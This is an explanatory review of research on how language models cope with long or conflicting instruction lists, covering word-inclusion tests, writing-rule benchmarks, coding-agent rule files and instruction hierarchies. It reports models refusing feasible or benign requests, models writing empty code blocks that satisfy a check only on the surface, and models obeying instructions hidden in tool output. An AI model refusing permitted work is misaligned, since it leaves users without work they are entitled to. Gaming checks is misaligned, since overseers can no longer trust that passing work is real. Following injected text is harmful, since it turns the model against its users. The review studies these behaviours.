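Randomly assigning groups rulebooks of different lengths would be awkward in a hospital, but it is easy to run this kind of experiment on a language model. Experimenters choose a writing task, attach one instruction, then five, then ten, and use a program to check every reply against every instruction. The results seem to conflict. Models fail to keep to a handful of strict writing rules, yet some can work thousands of required words into a report. In a large test of a coding agent, making the rule file twenty times as long made no detectable difference.

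### How the experiments work

Harada and colleagues gave models 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, and varied the number of rules for each task from one to ten. The rules came from a list of 15 and covered things like length, required words and bullet points. Using the same tasks throughout matters because some earlier tests paired longer lists of rules with different tasks, which may also have been harder.

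A program can check rules like these by counting words or searching for a character. Asking another model to judge the replies is easier, and the model can also assess rules about tone. But when Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge replies that a program had already checked, it greatly overestimated how often the replies followed the rules.

| Rules | Joint compliance according to the program | Joint compliance according to GPT-4o |
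|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

When the number of rules rose from five to ten, joint compliance fell by 36 percentage points according to the program but by only 16 according to GPT-4o. An experimenter who relied on GPT-4o as the judge would have missed more than half of the decline. Vasileva points out that using a model as the judge is circular, because the judge has to keep track of many rules at once, which models do badly.

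Programs also make mistakes, often because they are too strict. An audit of an early version of Vasileva's test found problems with 10.2 per cent of about 56,000 recorded failures. Most of these came from notes that models had added to their answers. For example, a model might write an essay without the letter "j" and then break the rule by adding a note that it had avoided "j". Vasileva later had models mark where their answers began and ended, and scored only the marked text.

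Compliance also depends on whether any reply could follow all the rules. Vasileva screened out incompatible sets, as did Harada and colleagues, but Anand and Chattaraj deliberately didn't, arguing that nobody screens real prompts. Of the 231 possible pairs among their 22 instructions, 15 were impossible to satisfy together. A random set of twenty instructions contains 190 pairs, so it would typically include about twelve impossible ones. Per-rule compliance fell from about 96 per cent with one instruction to between 20 and 60 per cent with twenty, depending on the model, but these conflicts made part of that fall unavoidable.

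### Lists of required words

The test that drew most attention to large numbers of instructions was IFScale, from *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 20 models to write a business report, and every rule was to include a particular word, such as "accountability". The number of required words ranged from 10 to 500, and a program searched each report for exact matches.

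With 500 required words, the best model included 68 per cent of them, leaving out about 160. Compliance declined in three different ways.

| Pattern | Examples | What happened as the list grew |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | Nearly perfect up to at least 150 words, then a decline |
| Steady | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Roughly the same loss for each added word |
| Early collapse | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout | A steep fall at the start, levelling off at 7 to 15 per cent |

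These are per-rule figures, so accumulation can't explain the decline.

Models mostly failed by leaving words out. With 500 words on the list, Llama 4 Scout omitted about 35 words for each one it included in the wrong form, such as "accountable" for "accountability". Models were also more likely to include words near the top of the list, especially when it had 150 to 200 entries, but this effect faded with longer lists. Putting the most important rules first may therefore help with a moderately long list but do little for a very long one.

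Some of the decline may have come from a tendency to write short reports. When given 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens (the words and word fragments in which models process text), so roughly every third word had to come from the list. Its reports also became less coherent as the lists grew, although most other models' reports didn't.

When Arize repeated the test in May 2026, three of the original models performed much as they had before, but newer models included all 500 words. Arize had to expand the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find their limits.

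| Model | Result with longer lists |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Started dropping words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Included about half at 5,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Did very well up to 5,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | Included 99 per cent up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000 |

Some failures at these lengths had little to do with losing track of the instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 refused some requests because unrelated words on the list happened to trigger a safety filter. When the list exceeded 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and explained, reasonably, that a report required to contain 5,000 arbitrary words wasn't practical.

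Arize sells tools for monitoring AI systems, and its results for GPT-5.5 come from only 92 requests. But the improvement is far too large to be due to chance, and models released since May 2026 may do better still. Anyone who still cites the original test to tell operators to stay below 200 instructions is relying on results from old models.

A model that includes 99 per cent of 5,000 required words still misses 50, so the share of replies that include every word would be close to zero. Including a required word is also easier than following a rule that the model must track throughout a reply, like the hotel's 120-word limit.

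### Stricter writing rules

Vasileva's test used 36 types of rule, many of them harder to follow than a required word. A model might have to write an exact number of sentences, make each sentence longer than the last or use no word twice. Average per-rule compliance across the 15 models closely followed a simple formula:

per-rule compliance = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

where k is the number of rules. Each added rule reduces per-rule compliance to 92.2 per cent of its previous level. Vasileva fitted the formula to results for one to eight rules, and it then predicted the results for nine to twelve with an average error of only 0.2 percentage points.

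| Rules | Per-rule compliance from the formula | Observed per-rule compliance | Observed joint compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| 8 | 40.8% | 40.7% | 5.7% |
| 12 | 29.5% | 29.2% | 1.4% |

As the number of rules grew, the models became worse at following each one and also had more rules they could break. GPT-5.5, the best of them, fell below 50 per cent joint compliance at seven rules, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

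Compliance varied a lot with the type of rule. The second column below shows compliance when the rule was given alone, and the third shows average compliance over sets of one to twelve rules.

| Rule | Alone | Average over all sets |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a particular word | 98% | 90% |
| Include particular words | 98% | 80% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |

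Models followed each of the four rules almost perfectly when it was the only one. When other rules were present, they still usually included the required words but often wrote the wrong number of paragraphs. IFScale tested required words, one of the types of rule that models follow most reliably alongside others, so its results probably understate how hard it is to follow long lists of mixed rules.

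Some of the successes are also only surface compliance, of the kind that Provan found on the mine's hazard cards. One rule required a certain number of code blocks, and in 82 per cent of the replies that passed, the models had written empty ones, which a program that only counts blocks would still accept.

### Why joint compliance was higher than the average predicts

The 5.7 per cent rate of compliance with all eight rules is about 75 times the 0.08 per cent predicted from the average per-rule rate (0.407⁸). Much of the gap arises because this prediction uses a single average for models with different compliance rates.

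When we raise each model's own per-rule rate to the eighth power, a strong model increases average joint compliance far more than a weak one lowers it.

| Model | Per-rule compliance with eight rules | Predicted joint compliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | 17.1% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 66.3% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53.8% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.2% | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.1% | Almost 0 |
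| Average of all 15 models | 40.8% | 1.5% |

Allowing for differences between models raises the prediction from 0.08 to 1.5 per cent, mostly because of GPT-5.5. The observed figure is still almost four times as high.

Differences between rules are a less certain explanation. Eight easy rules are easier to follow than eight hard ones, but this doesn't necessarily raise the average. Suppose a model follows easy rules 90 per cent of the time and hard rules 10 per cent, and an experimenter draws random pairs.

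| Pair | Share of pairs | Joint compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Two easy rules | 25% | 81% |
| One easy, one hard | 50% | 9% |
| Two hard rules | 25% | 1% |
| Average | | 25% |

The average rate for single rules is 50 per cent, and squaring it also gives 25 per cent. But if every pair had two easy rules or two hard ones, average joint compliance would be 41 per cent. Differences in difficulty therefore raise average joint compliance above the squared rate only if rules of similar difficulty tend to appear together. Vasileva's screening may have grouped rules this way, because it rejected about 82 per cent of the sets of eight and so changed which rules appeared together.

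Failures that affected a whole reply at once are another likely cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly marked which part of its reply was the answer only 47 per cent of the time. In the other replies, the program scored its reasoning as well as its answer, and many rules failed together. When Gemini marked its answer correctly, it tended to follow every rule. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to attempt about half of the achievable sets on which they failed.

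A single model like this can noticeably change the average. With eight rules, Gemini followed each one 30 per cent of the time. If it had followed all eight in 30 per cent of replies and none in the rest, it would have added two percentage points to the 15-model average, compared with almost nothing if its failures had been independent. This is compatible with Vasileva's finding that failures were nearly independent, because that finding is based on the median across models, which a few unusual models hardly affect.

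Pooled figures can therefore be too high or too low for a particular operator. The hotel uses one model with one set of rules, so its joint compliance could be far from 5.7 per cent.

### Attempts to prevent the decline

In Vasileva's tests, planning first didn't help. Self-correction and repeated attempts typically let models handle only one or two more rules before their rate of following all the rules at once fell below half.

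In the test of repeated attempts, three models each had five tries at each set of rules, and a set counted as a success if any reply followed every rule. The largest gains were 22 to 24 percentage points, compared with the 51 to 54 points expected if the attempts had been independent. The five replies were almost always different but tended to fail on the same sets, so a hotel that generated five replies and picked the best would gain less than it might expect.

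A larger output allowance helped DeepSeek V4 Pro more than planning did. With the larger allowance, its joint compliance fell below half at five rules instead of three. Some of the apparent inability to follow many rules may therefore be a lack of space to work out and finish the answer.

### Eighty rules in a short essay

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present. They set the first word, the closing sentence, the number of paragraphs and a range for the word count, and banned exclamation marks. Each of the other rules required or banned a particular word.

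The table gives joint compliance. Each observed figure is based on 160 replies. The last column extrapolates from Claude Sonnet 5's result with ten rules, assuming that extra rules only add chances to fail.

| Rules | Gemini Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Haiku | Qwen 35B | Qwen 27B | Sonnet 5 under accumulation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 94% | 85% | 73% | 59% | – |
| 20 | 83% | 75% | 59% | 45% | 35% | 88% |
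| 40 | 31% | 24% | 12% | 10% | 9% | 77% |
| 80 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 60% |
| 120 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 46% |

If Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably at 80 rules as it did with fewer, 60 per cent of its essays would have complied with all 80, but none did. If anything, the 60 per cent estimate is probably too low, because the added rules were easier than the fixed ones.

A result of zero would mean little if no essay could satisfy all the rules. With 80 rules, three essays by Gemini Flash and one by Qwen 27B satisfied them all, so at least some of the sets were achievable. No essay satisfied all the rules in sets of 120 or 160, and we can't tell from these results whether any could have.

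Eliav also scored the five fixed rules separately and found the same collapse by 80 rules. Because the number of fixed rules never changed, this is strong evidence that adding rules reduced compliance with the old ones. Limited attention could be the reason, but the rules could also have conflicted in practice, since dozens of required words are hard to fit into a short essay with a set number of words and paragraphs. The reports in IFScale had no word limit, so a model could fit in another required word by adding a sentence.

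Presenting the rules differently didn't prevent the collapse. Eliav tried bullet points, plain lines, prose and tables, and no format was reliably best. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message changed per-rule compliance by up to nine percentage points, but it raised compliance for two models, lowered it for two and made no clear difference for the fifth.

### How often a rule applies

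In these writing tests, adding a rule also gives the model more to do. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, separated the number of rules from the amount of work. GPT-4o mini had to copy out a meaningless text while replacing certain words with others. Each rule covered one word, and Kutomanov could change the number of rules while keeping the number of replacements the same.

The study defines a model's instruction capacity as the number of rules it can handle while making a given share of replacements correctly. At 95 per cent correct, GPT-4o mini's capacity was about 37 or 38 rules, but it fell to 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. Accuracy therefore depended on how often the rules applied as well as how many there were. The effect of frequency resembles the one in Geneva, where staff washed their hands on a smaller share of occasions when those occasions came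 more often.

Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, later tested seven models with a revised method and found that their capacity, measured at 50 per cent correct, ranged from 10 to 36 rules. The method distinguishes between applying a rule wrongly, losing one's place in the text and changing a word that no rule covers. The distinction matters for other tests too, because a model that skips a paragraph can appear to have forgotten every rule that applied there.

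### A longer rule file that made no difference

Copying random words is very different from ordinary work. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code on two real software projects. The rule file required the agent to start every function (a named block of code that does one job) it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Without the rule, the agent never added the comment, so any that appeared were a response to the rule.

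McMillan varied the length of the rule file, the position of the rule within it and the number of other files. The added text covered topics common in real rule files. The main results come from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Length of rule file | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| 25 lines | 60.0% |
| 100 lines | 65.2% |
| 250 lines | 67.7% |
| 500 lines | 64.0% |

Compliance was lowest with the shortest file, though the differences could easily be due to chance. A further analysis favoured no effect of length over an effect by about ten to one, under its assumptions about how large an effect might be. The experiment had only a 70 per cent chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points, so it doesn't rule out a small effect. It also provides no evidence about files of several thousand lines.

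The rule's position made no detectable difference either. Compliance was 67.7 per cent with the rule at the top of a 250-line file, 64.0 per cent in the middle and 61.8 per cent at the bottom. Adding more rule files had no clear effect.

More surprisingly, adding a contradictory rule made almost no difference to how often the agent added the comment. In some sessions, a second file included a rule that comments should appear above functions, "never inside the function body itself". The agent added the comment to 64.1 per cent of functions with this file present and 63.7 per cent without it. But McMillan measured compliance with only one of the two rules. Joint compliance must have been zero, because the agent broke the second file's rule whenever it added the comment. The result may also depend on which rule was more specific, since the agent had a reason for the comment (an internal audit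 system) and exact wording to copy.

### Compliance within a session

Compliance did fall as the agent worked. The odds that it would add the comment were 5.6 per cent lower with each additional function in a session. If the decline were steady, a session that started at 80 per cent compliance would be at about 64 per cent by the fifteenth function.

The decline was uneven and depended on the task. The odds fell by about 17 per cent per function when the agent built an analytics page and by 4.5 per cent when it reorganised a sidebar, but there was no overall trend when it added a login system. In sessions where the agent missed at least one function, the first miss was typically the fourth function, but the agent still added the comment to 55 per cent of later functions.

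McMillan set out to test other things and noticed this pattern while analysing the data, so it needs confirmation. Functions written later in a session may also differ from earlier ones. But other research is consistent with it. Kutomanov describes a test called SEQUOR, in which models' compliance with even a single rule fell by more than 11 per cent between the first and last turns of a 50-turn conversation. In another test Kutomanov describes, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22 percentage points. Reminding an agent of a rule as it works may therefore improve compliance more than shortening the file it read at the start.

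Sessions rarely complied in full unless the task was small. Of the 1,150 main sessions with a rule file, 394 had no missed functions, but nearly all of these involved small tasks that needed only one or two functions. McMillan's totals imply that at most about 16 of the 690 longer sessions, or around 2 per cent, were fully compliant. If the audit system needed the comment on every function, a team would have to add missing comments after almost every long session, whether its rule file had 25 lines or 500.

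### Why the results differ

The studies changed different things and measured different kinds of compliance.

| Study | What the experimenter added | Did the additions apply to the same piece of work? | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | Required words | Yes | Per-rule | Best model at 68% with 500 words |
| Arize | Required words | Yes | Per-rule | Newer models perfect at 500 words |
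| Vasileva | Mixed writing rules | Yes | Per-rule and joint | 41% per rule and 6% joint with eight rules |
| Eliav | Required and banned words, alongside five fixed rules | Yes | Joint | Near zero with 80 rules |
| McMillan | Text on topics common in rule files | Probably little of it | One rule | No detectable change up to 500 lines |

The studies disagree partly because some measure compliance with each rule and others measure compliance with all the rules at once. A model that follows 99 per cent of 5,000 rules scores well on the first measure but fails the second. This doesn't explain why newer models in Arize's test included all 500 words while Claude Sonnet 5 never followed all of Eliav's 80 rules, since both results are about following every rule. The likely reasons are the type of rule and the space available. Eliav's essays had to be short and have a set number of paragraphs, and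 Vasileva found that models often get the paragraph count wrong when they have other rules to follow.

McMillan's result differs mainly because a longer file doesn't necessarily contain more rules that apply to the task. The agent had to add the same comment however long the file was, and most of the other text probably didn't affect how a function should begin. In the writing tests, every added rule applied to the same reply. A long rulebook could therefore be easier to follow than a short list of strict rules if few of its rules apply to the task.

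The comment was also a very simple requirement, because it applied to every function and the agent never had to work out whether it was relevant. Kutomanov's models had to find the right rule for each word, and longer lists made them less accurate. If the hotel adds thirty rules about situations that rarely arise, its model may still keep replies under 120 words but fail to identify when one of the new rules applies. McMillan's experiment doesn't test for that failure.

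Real prompts fall between these extremes. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on instructions from real applications, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 rules. Models rarely followed the longest ones perfectly, and according to Kutomanov, the best model fully complied with fewer than 30 per cent of the instructions. A model can score this low while following most rules. If it followed each of 12 rules 90 per cent of the time and its failures were independent, it would follow all 12 only 28 per cent of the time. The longer instructions also came from different applications, so they may have been harder for reasons other than their length.

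## Instructions to models that conflict with one another

When a model breaks more rules as its list gets longer, there may be too many rules for it to follow, or some of them may conflict. An operator needs to know which, because rewording a single line may fix a conflict, but a list that is too long has to be shortened. Two studies from 2026 seem to give opposite answers about the cause.

### Testing every pair

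Anand and Chattaraj gave three models every pair of their 22 instructions. They compared how often the models followed both instructions with the rate predicted from how often the models followed each one alone. The table leaves out the 15 pairs that are impossible to follow together.

| Model | Possible pairs that did worse than predicted | Pairs that did better than predicted | Per-rule compliance with twenty instructions |
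|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 42 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34 | 48 | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 | 27 | 20% |

Anand and Chattaraj emphasise that Sonnet's 26 pairs are 12 per cent of the 216 possible pairs. That percentage is only a rough estimate, because their 95 per cent confidence interval, 4.6 to 11.6 per cent, doesn't contain it.

Some of these conflicts would be hard to predict from the instructions' wording. Sonnet always wrote exactly five bullet points or included a section of assumptions when that was its only instruction, but it never did both when given both instructions. It probably listed the assumptions as extra bullets, although nothing required it to. It also never combined a closing line beginning "Summary:" with a line stating its confidence.

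In all three models, pairs of instructions exceeded their predicted compliance more often than they fell short of it. For example, an instruction to name sources was easier to follow when another instruction required a section where the sources could go. GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicts but the lowest compliance with twenty instructions, so conflicts between pairs can't be the main reason its compliance collapsed. Anand and Chattaraj accept this in an appendix, although in their main text they name interference between instructions as the cause.

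The conflicts also varied from model to model. Across all 231 instruction pairs, the correlation between any two models' results was only 0.23 to 0.28, and some of that comes from pairs that are impossible for every model. An operator who switches models therefore can't assume that a list of known conflicts still applies.

### What one format instruction cost

Nine of the fifteen impossible pairs involve an instruction to reply in valid JSON, a machine-readable data format that doesn't allow ordinary headings or bullet points. Anand and Chattaraj give an example in which GPT-5-mini replied in valid JSON but broke four other instructions.

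| Instruction | GPT-5-mini's reply | Possible alongside JSON? |
|---|---|---|
| Reply in valid JSON | Followed | – |
| Mention a year | Followed | Yes |
| Use at most 50 words | Followed | Yes |
| Use the word "therefore" | Followed | Yes |
| End with a line that begins "Summary:" | Broke | No |
| Include a section headed "Assumptions" | Broke | No |
| Begin with a title of at most ten words | Broke | Yes |
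| Write everything in lowercase | Broke | Yes |

They say that choosing JSON made all four failed instructions impossible to follow, but their own list of impossible pairs includes only the summary line and the heading. GPT-5-mini broke the limit on the title by putting all 29 words on one line, but it could have spread the JSON over several lines. JSON doesn't require capital letters either. The conflict therefore accounts for two of the four failures, and the model could have avoided the other two.

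We can also use the list of impossible pairs to estimate how much of the overall decline was unavoidable. If a model given all 22 instructions drops JSON, lowercase, an instruction to put the whole reply in a code block and one of two incompatible length limits, the remaining 18 (82 per cent) contain no impossible pair. If it keeps JSON, it can follow at most 12 (55 per cent).

The limits are similar for sets of twenty, which leave out only two instructions. Sonnet's 60 per cent falls between the two limits, so poor choices between conflicting instructions could explain much of its shortfall. GPT-5-mini's 20 per cent is far below both, so most of its failures must have had another cause.

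### Why another study found little interference

Across 601 pairs of rules, Vasileva found an average phi of 0.067, which means that failures hardly coincided. More than half the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. Phi would be negative for a pair if models tended to keep one rule at the expense of the other, but only one pair was below −0.05. Vasileva concludes that interference between particular rules doesn't drive the decline.

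Unlike Anand and Chattaraj, Vasileva screened out sets of incompatible rules. Vasileva also avoided rules likely to cause conflicts. One candidate required sentence lengths to follow the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. This fixed the number, length and order of the sentences, so Vasileva replaced it with a looser rule.

Screening can't be the whole explanation, however, because it removes impossible combinations, and Anand and Chattaraj also found conflicts among possible ones. The two measures also capture different things. Suppose the hotel's model always follows each of two rules when it receives that rule alone. The table shows three ways 100 replies might turn out when it receives both.

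| Followed both | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | Joint rate minus prediction | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | −50 points | +1 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | −75 points | 0 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | −100 points | −1 |

Anand and Chattaraj's measure would count all three rows as conflicts, but phi is negative only in the last. In the middle row, each rule halves compliance with the other, yet phi is zero. A phi near zero shows that a model's failures are independent once it has both rules, not that adding the second rule left compliance with the first unchanged.

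Both results can therefore be right. They fit Harada and colleagues' finding that instructions lowered compliance with one another, but failures looked independent once the rates accounted for this effect. Vasileva's analysis is good evidence that models seldom face a strict choice between two compatible rules, but weak evidence against interference in general.

Vasileva also reports that compliance was 26 percentage points higher with one rule, and about 1 point higher with twelve, than it would be if models followed each rule independently, and calls the difference "synergy". With only one rule, the gap can't come from rules reinforcing one another. The prediction appears to use each rule's average compliance rate across lists of every length. Models followed 71 per cent of rules given alone but only 43 per cent overall, so compliance on the shortest lists was bound to exceed that average.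 Vasileva acknowledges in an appendix that the synergy is an artefact of these base rates.

### What models give up

Vasileva also wrote 444 tasks that no reply could fully satisfy, such as including "telephone" without using the letter "e". An appendix gives the number as 57. The table shows which rule the models kept in three kinds of conflict, and how often they followed each rule when it was given alone.

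| Conflicting rules | Followed when given alone | Followed in the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Include a particular word | 98% | 73% |
| Avoid a particular letter | 47% | 0% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 91% |
| Include numbers that add up to a set total | 49% | 0% |
| Alternate between longer and shorter sentences | 87% | 56% |
| Make each sentence longer than the previous two combined | 64% | 0% |

Vasileva explains these results with three separate preferences. Two of them are opposed, since one favours concrete requirements over abstract prohibitions and the other favours prohibitions over requirements. A simpler explanation is that in each conflict the models kept the rule they found easier to follow on its own. Often they followed neither rule, as in 27 per cent of cases in the first conflict, although they could always have followed one.

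Difficulty is a poor basis for choosing between conflicting rules, since the harder one may matter more. The results come from arbitrary writing rules, so they don't show that a model would also drop a difficult safety rule. But an operator who cares which rule a model follows should state which one takes priority.

Operators may not notice when a model has dropped a rule. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, searched for phrases that would alert the user to a conflict, and found them in at most 2.92 per cent of the replies in which a model had followed one of two conflicting instructions. *ConInstruct* (2025) reports that telling models to point out conflicts and ask for clarification works, but that they then also ask when there is no conflict.

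### Conflicts in coding agents' system prompts

Real system prompts contain conflicts too. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) examined the prompts of three coding agents: Claude Code (1,490 lines), Codex CLI (298 lines) and Gemini CLI (245 lines). Mason divided the Claude Code prompt into 56 blocks, compared blocks that covered the same subject and found 21 problems.

Four direct contradictions concerned TodoWrite, a tool for keeping a to-do list. One part of the prompt told the agent always to use it, while the instructions for saving code changes and submitting them for review told it never to. Mason argues that the agent must break one of these instructions. But a human reader would probably treat the narrower instruction as an exception, and the agent may do the same. Mason analysed only the text, and McMillan's contradictory rule file showed that a contradiction may have little effect in use.

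Thirteen of the other problems were overlaps, where the prompt repeated a rule in two or three places with slightly different wording. One such rule required the agent to read a file before editing it. The copies agreed when Mason checked them, but they could start to conflict if someone edited one and forgot the others. Rulebooks that grow by addition are especially likely to contain such copies.

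One instruction in Gemini CLI's prompt required a sentence of explanation before every tool call, while another limited replies to fewer than three lines and banned routine narration of tool use. An agent can't follow both on a multi-step task.

Mason also asked a series of models to read the three prompts and note anything interesting. They reported 152 findings, but nobody recorded which were correct, and a revised version of the paper withdraws an earlier claim that human review had guarded against invented ones. The models reported about eight findings per 100 lines in the longest prompt and nine in the shortest. If most problems were conflicts between pairs of lines, we would expect about six times as many per line in the longest prompt as in the shortest. The longest prompt also received far more passes. But many of the findings weren't conflicts, so this is only weak evidence about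 how conflicts increase with prompt length.

### Conflicts that models miss when reading

Mason estimates that a simple program could have found 20 of the 21 problems in Claude Code's prompt by checking which blocks covered the same subject. Other conflicts are much harder to find in the text. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) gave two models twelve rules for writing code. One was that a function should preserve the type of number it receives, so it should accept decimals. Another was that a function must report an error if its input is invalid, for example if it has the wrong type.

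Mitsui then asked both models for a function that calculates octagonal numbers. With only the first rule, both wrote one that returned 29.75 for 3.5, which was the reference answer. With all twelve rules, both wrote functions that rejected 3.5 because they treated a decimal as the wrong type. Removing the rule about invalid input restored the reference answer, but removing any of the other ten added rules did not.

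Mitsui also showed each model the rules and asked it five times which ones conflicted with the rule about number types. Neither model ever named the rule about invalid input. Running the recorded case exposed this conflict immediately. The models did better when Mitsui wrote new rules that openly contradicted existing ones, but one found only five of the eleven conflicts and the other found nine.

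The hidden conflict involved one pair of rules, and Mitsui found it hard to cause such damage deliberately. Eleven unrelated rules overturned a recorded decision in 3 of 51 cases, and rules written to oppose the decisions overturned them no more often. Conflicts may be more common in large projects, where many decisions affect the same code. A recorded case also reveals a conflict only if the conflict changes the case's result.

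### Trade-offs in model specifications

Model specifications contain broad principles, which can conflict in situations their writers didn't imagine. To find such situations, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had models write over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph without caveats, promising a company's board that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve its IT costs. The model has to weigh doing the task as asked against the interests of the business.

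Twelve models answered the requests, and their replies diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues then checked replies from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Three models, including one of the five, judged by majority vote whether each reply complied.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five replies passed | Some passed | None passed |
|---|---|---|---|
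| Drawn from all requests | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| Drawn from those on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

They regard cases in which no reply passed as a sign of problems in the specification, such as direct contradictions. For instance, when a request could serve either research or harm, helping might breach the safety principles, while refusing might breach the principle "assume best intentions". But the five models came from the same developer, so a shared fault could also explain why none of their replies passed. At least one reply passed for about 95 per cent of the requests that caused strong disagreement, so a model could have satisfied the specification in those cases. Direct contradictions therefore seem uncommon even among requests designed to provoke them.

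Vague wording may be a bigger problem. One judge objected to 48 per cent of replies and the other two to about 36 per cent. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the reply because it contained nothing false, while another thought the omissions made it inaccurate. When a principle is this open to interpretation, a model can seem to break it even if the principle conflicts with no other.

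### Priority between sources

A priority order settles some conflicts in advance by stating whose instructions a model should follow. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists five levels of authority in OpenAI's Model Spec: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Many developers use a simpler order in which the system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks anything the model reads through a tool, such as a web page or an email.

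If a guest asks the hotel's model who is staying next door, the model should obey the hotel's rule against discussing other guests. If a web page it consults contains an instruction to recommend a rival hotel, the model should ignore that instruction. Ranking instructions by source doesn't help when two lines of the hotel's system prompt conflict, because both come from the same source.

Early tests found that models often ignored the order of priority. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models and found that separating the system prompt from the user's message didn't reliably give the system prompt priority, even in simple formatting conflicts. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models and found that they still differed widely. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and others favoured neither.

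The best models now do much better. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work for the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts in *IH-Benchmark*.

| Model | Kept to the system prompt against the user | Kept to the user's request against text from a tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
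| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

When the instructions didn't conflict, the models passed 97 to 98 per cent of similar tests, so the conflicts caused most of these failures. Grok's results show that a model can reliably resist users but still obey instructions hidden in a tool's output.

McCauley and colleagues raised average compliance with the system prompt from 78 to 93 per cent by adding clauses that told models to ignore attempts to override a rule. When they also prescribed how the model should refuse, the score fell to 85 per cent. A reply then had to meet two requirements to pass, so the fall doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often.

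### Position and rank

A system prompt comes before the user's messages, the software marks it as a system message, and it usually reads like a policy. Laddha and colleagues separated these features by moving the same text around in conversations with 14 models that anyone can download.

When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models followed the first one in 72 to 95 per cent of the replies that followed either. When the lines were in separate messages, the figure was 23 to 63 per cent. If a system prompt contains a contradiction, the model will therefore probably follow whichever line comes first, even if the other is more important. Position hardly mattered in Vasileva's tests, where the rules were compatible.

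Models followed policies in the system prompt less reliably than operators might expect. When a policy there conflicted with a later line, Qwen 3 models followed the policy only 6 to 17 per cent of the time. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to respect a priority order, did so 63 and 76 per cent of the time. In tasks that involved tools or files, every model followed the policy less often in the system prompt than in a labelled user message, possibly in part because the tool descriptions also sit in the system prompt. Most of the instructions tested were a single line, and the leading commercial models may behave differently.

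Some agents need more than three or four ranks of instructions. A coding agent might receive rules from a company, a team, a project and several tools, and should trust each to a different degree. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore gave each instruction one of up to twelve ranks and told models to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflicted. The best models succeeded on only about 40 per cent of tasks.

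That figure may understate how well models rank instructions, because they had to follow every winning instruction to succeed. The coding tasks had about six winning style rules each. A model that followed each rule 86 per cent of the time would follow all six about 40 per cent of the time if its failures were independent. But success also fell when the researchers added ranks without changing the number of winning rules, so sorting out the ranks was itself difficult. Changing only how the prompt displayed the ranks lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8 per cent.

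Developers can train models to respect a priority order, but only if the grader applies that order correctly. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that models acting as judges tended to prefer replies that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt. On short tasks in which the user and the system prompt often conflicted, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A developer who relied on such a judge could reward a model for ignoring the system prompt.

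## Rules taught in training: model specifications

Developers teach a model the rules in a specification in several ways, including grading its replies. Anthropic's constitution is 20,000 words long, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) in the podcast *Scaling Laws*. A model trained on it doesn't have to read it before telling a hotel guest the price of a late checkout. The experiments on prompts gave models their rules and their task together, so the results may not apply to rules learned in training.

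### How a specification enters training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic combines documents, demonstrations and graded replies. The invented examples below show how each could teach a model to admit when it is unsure.

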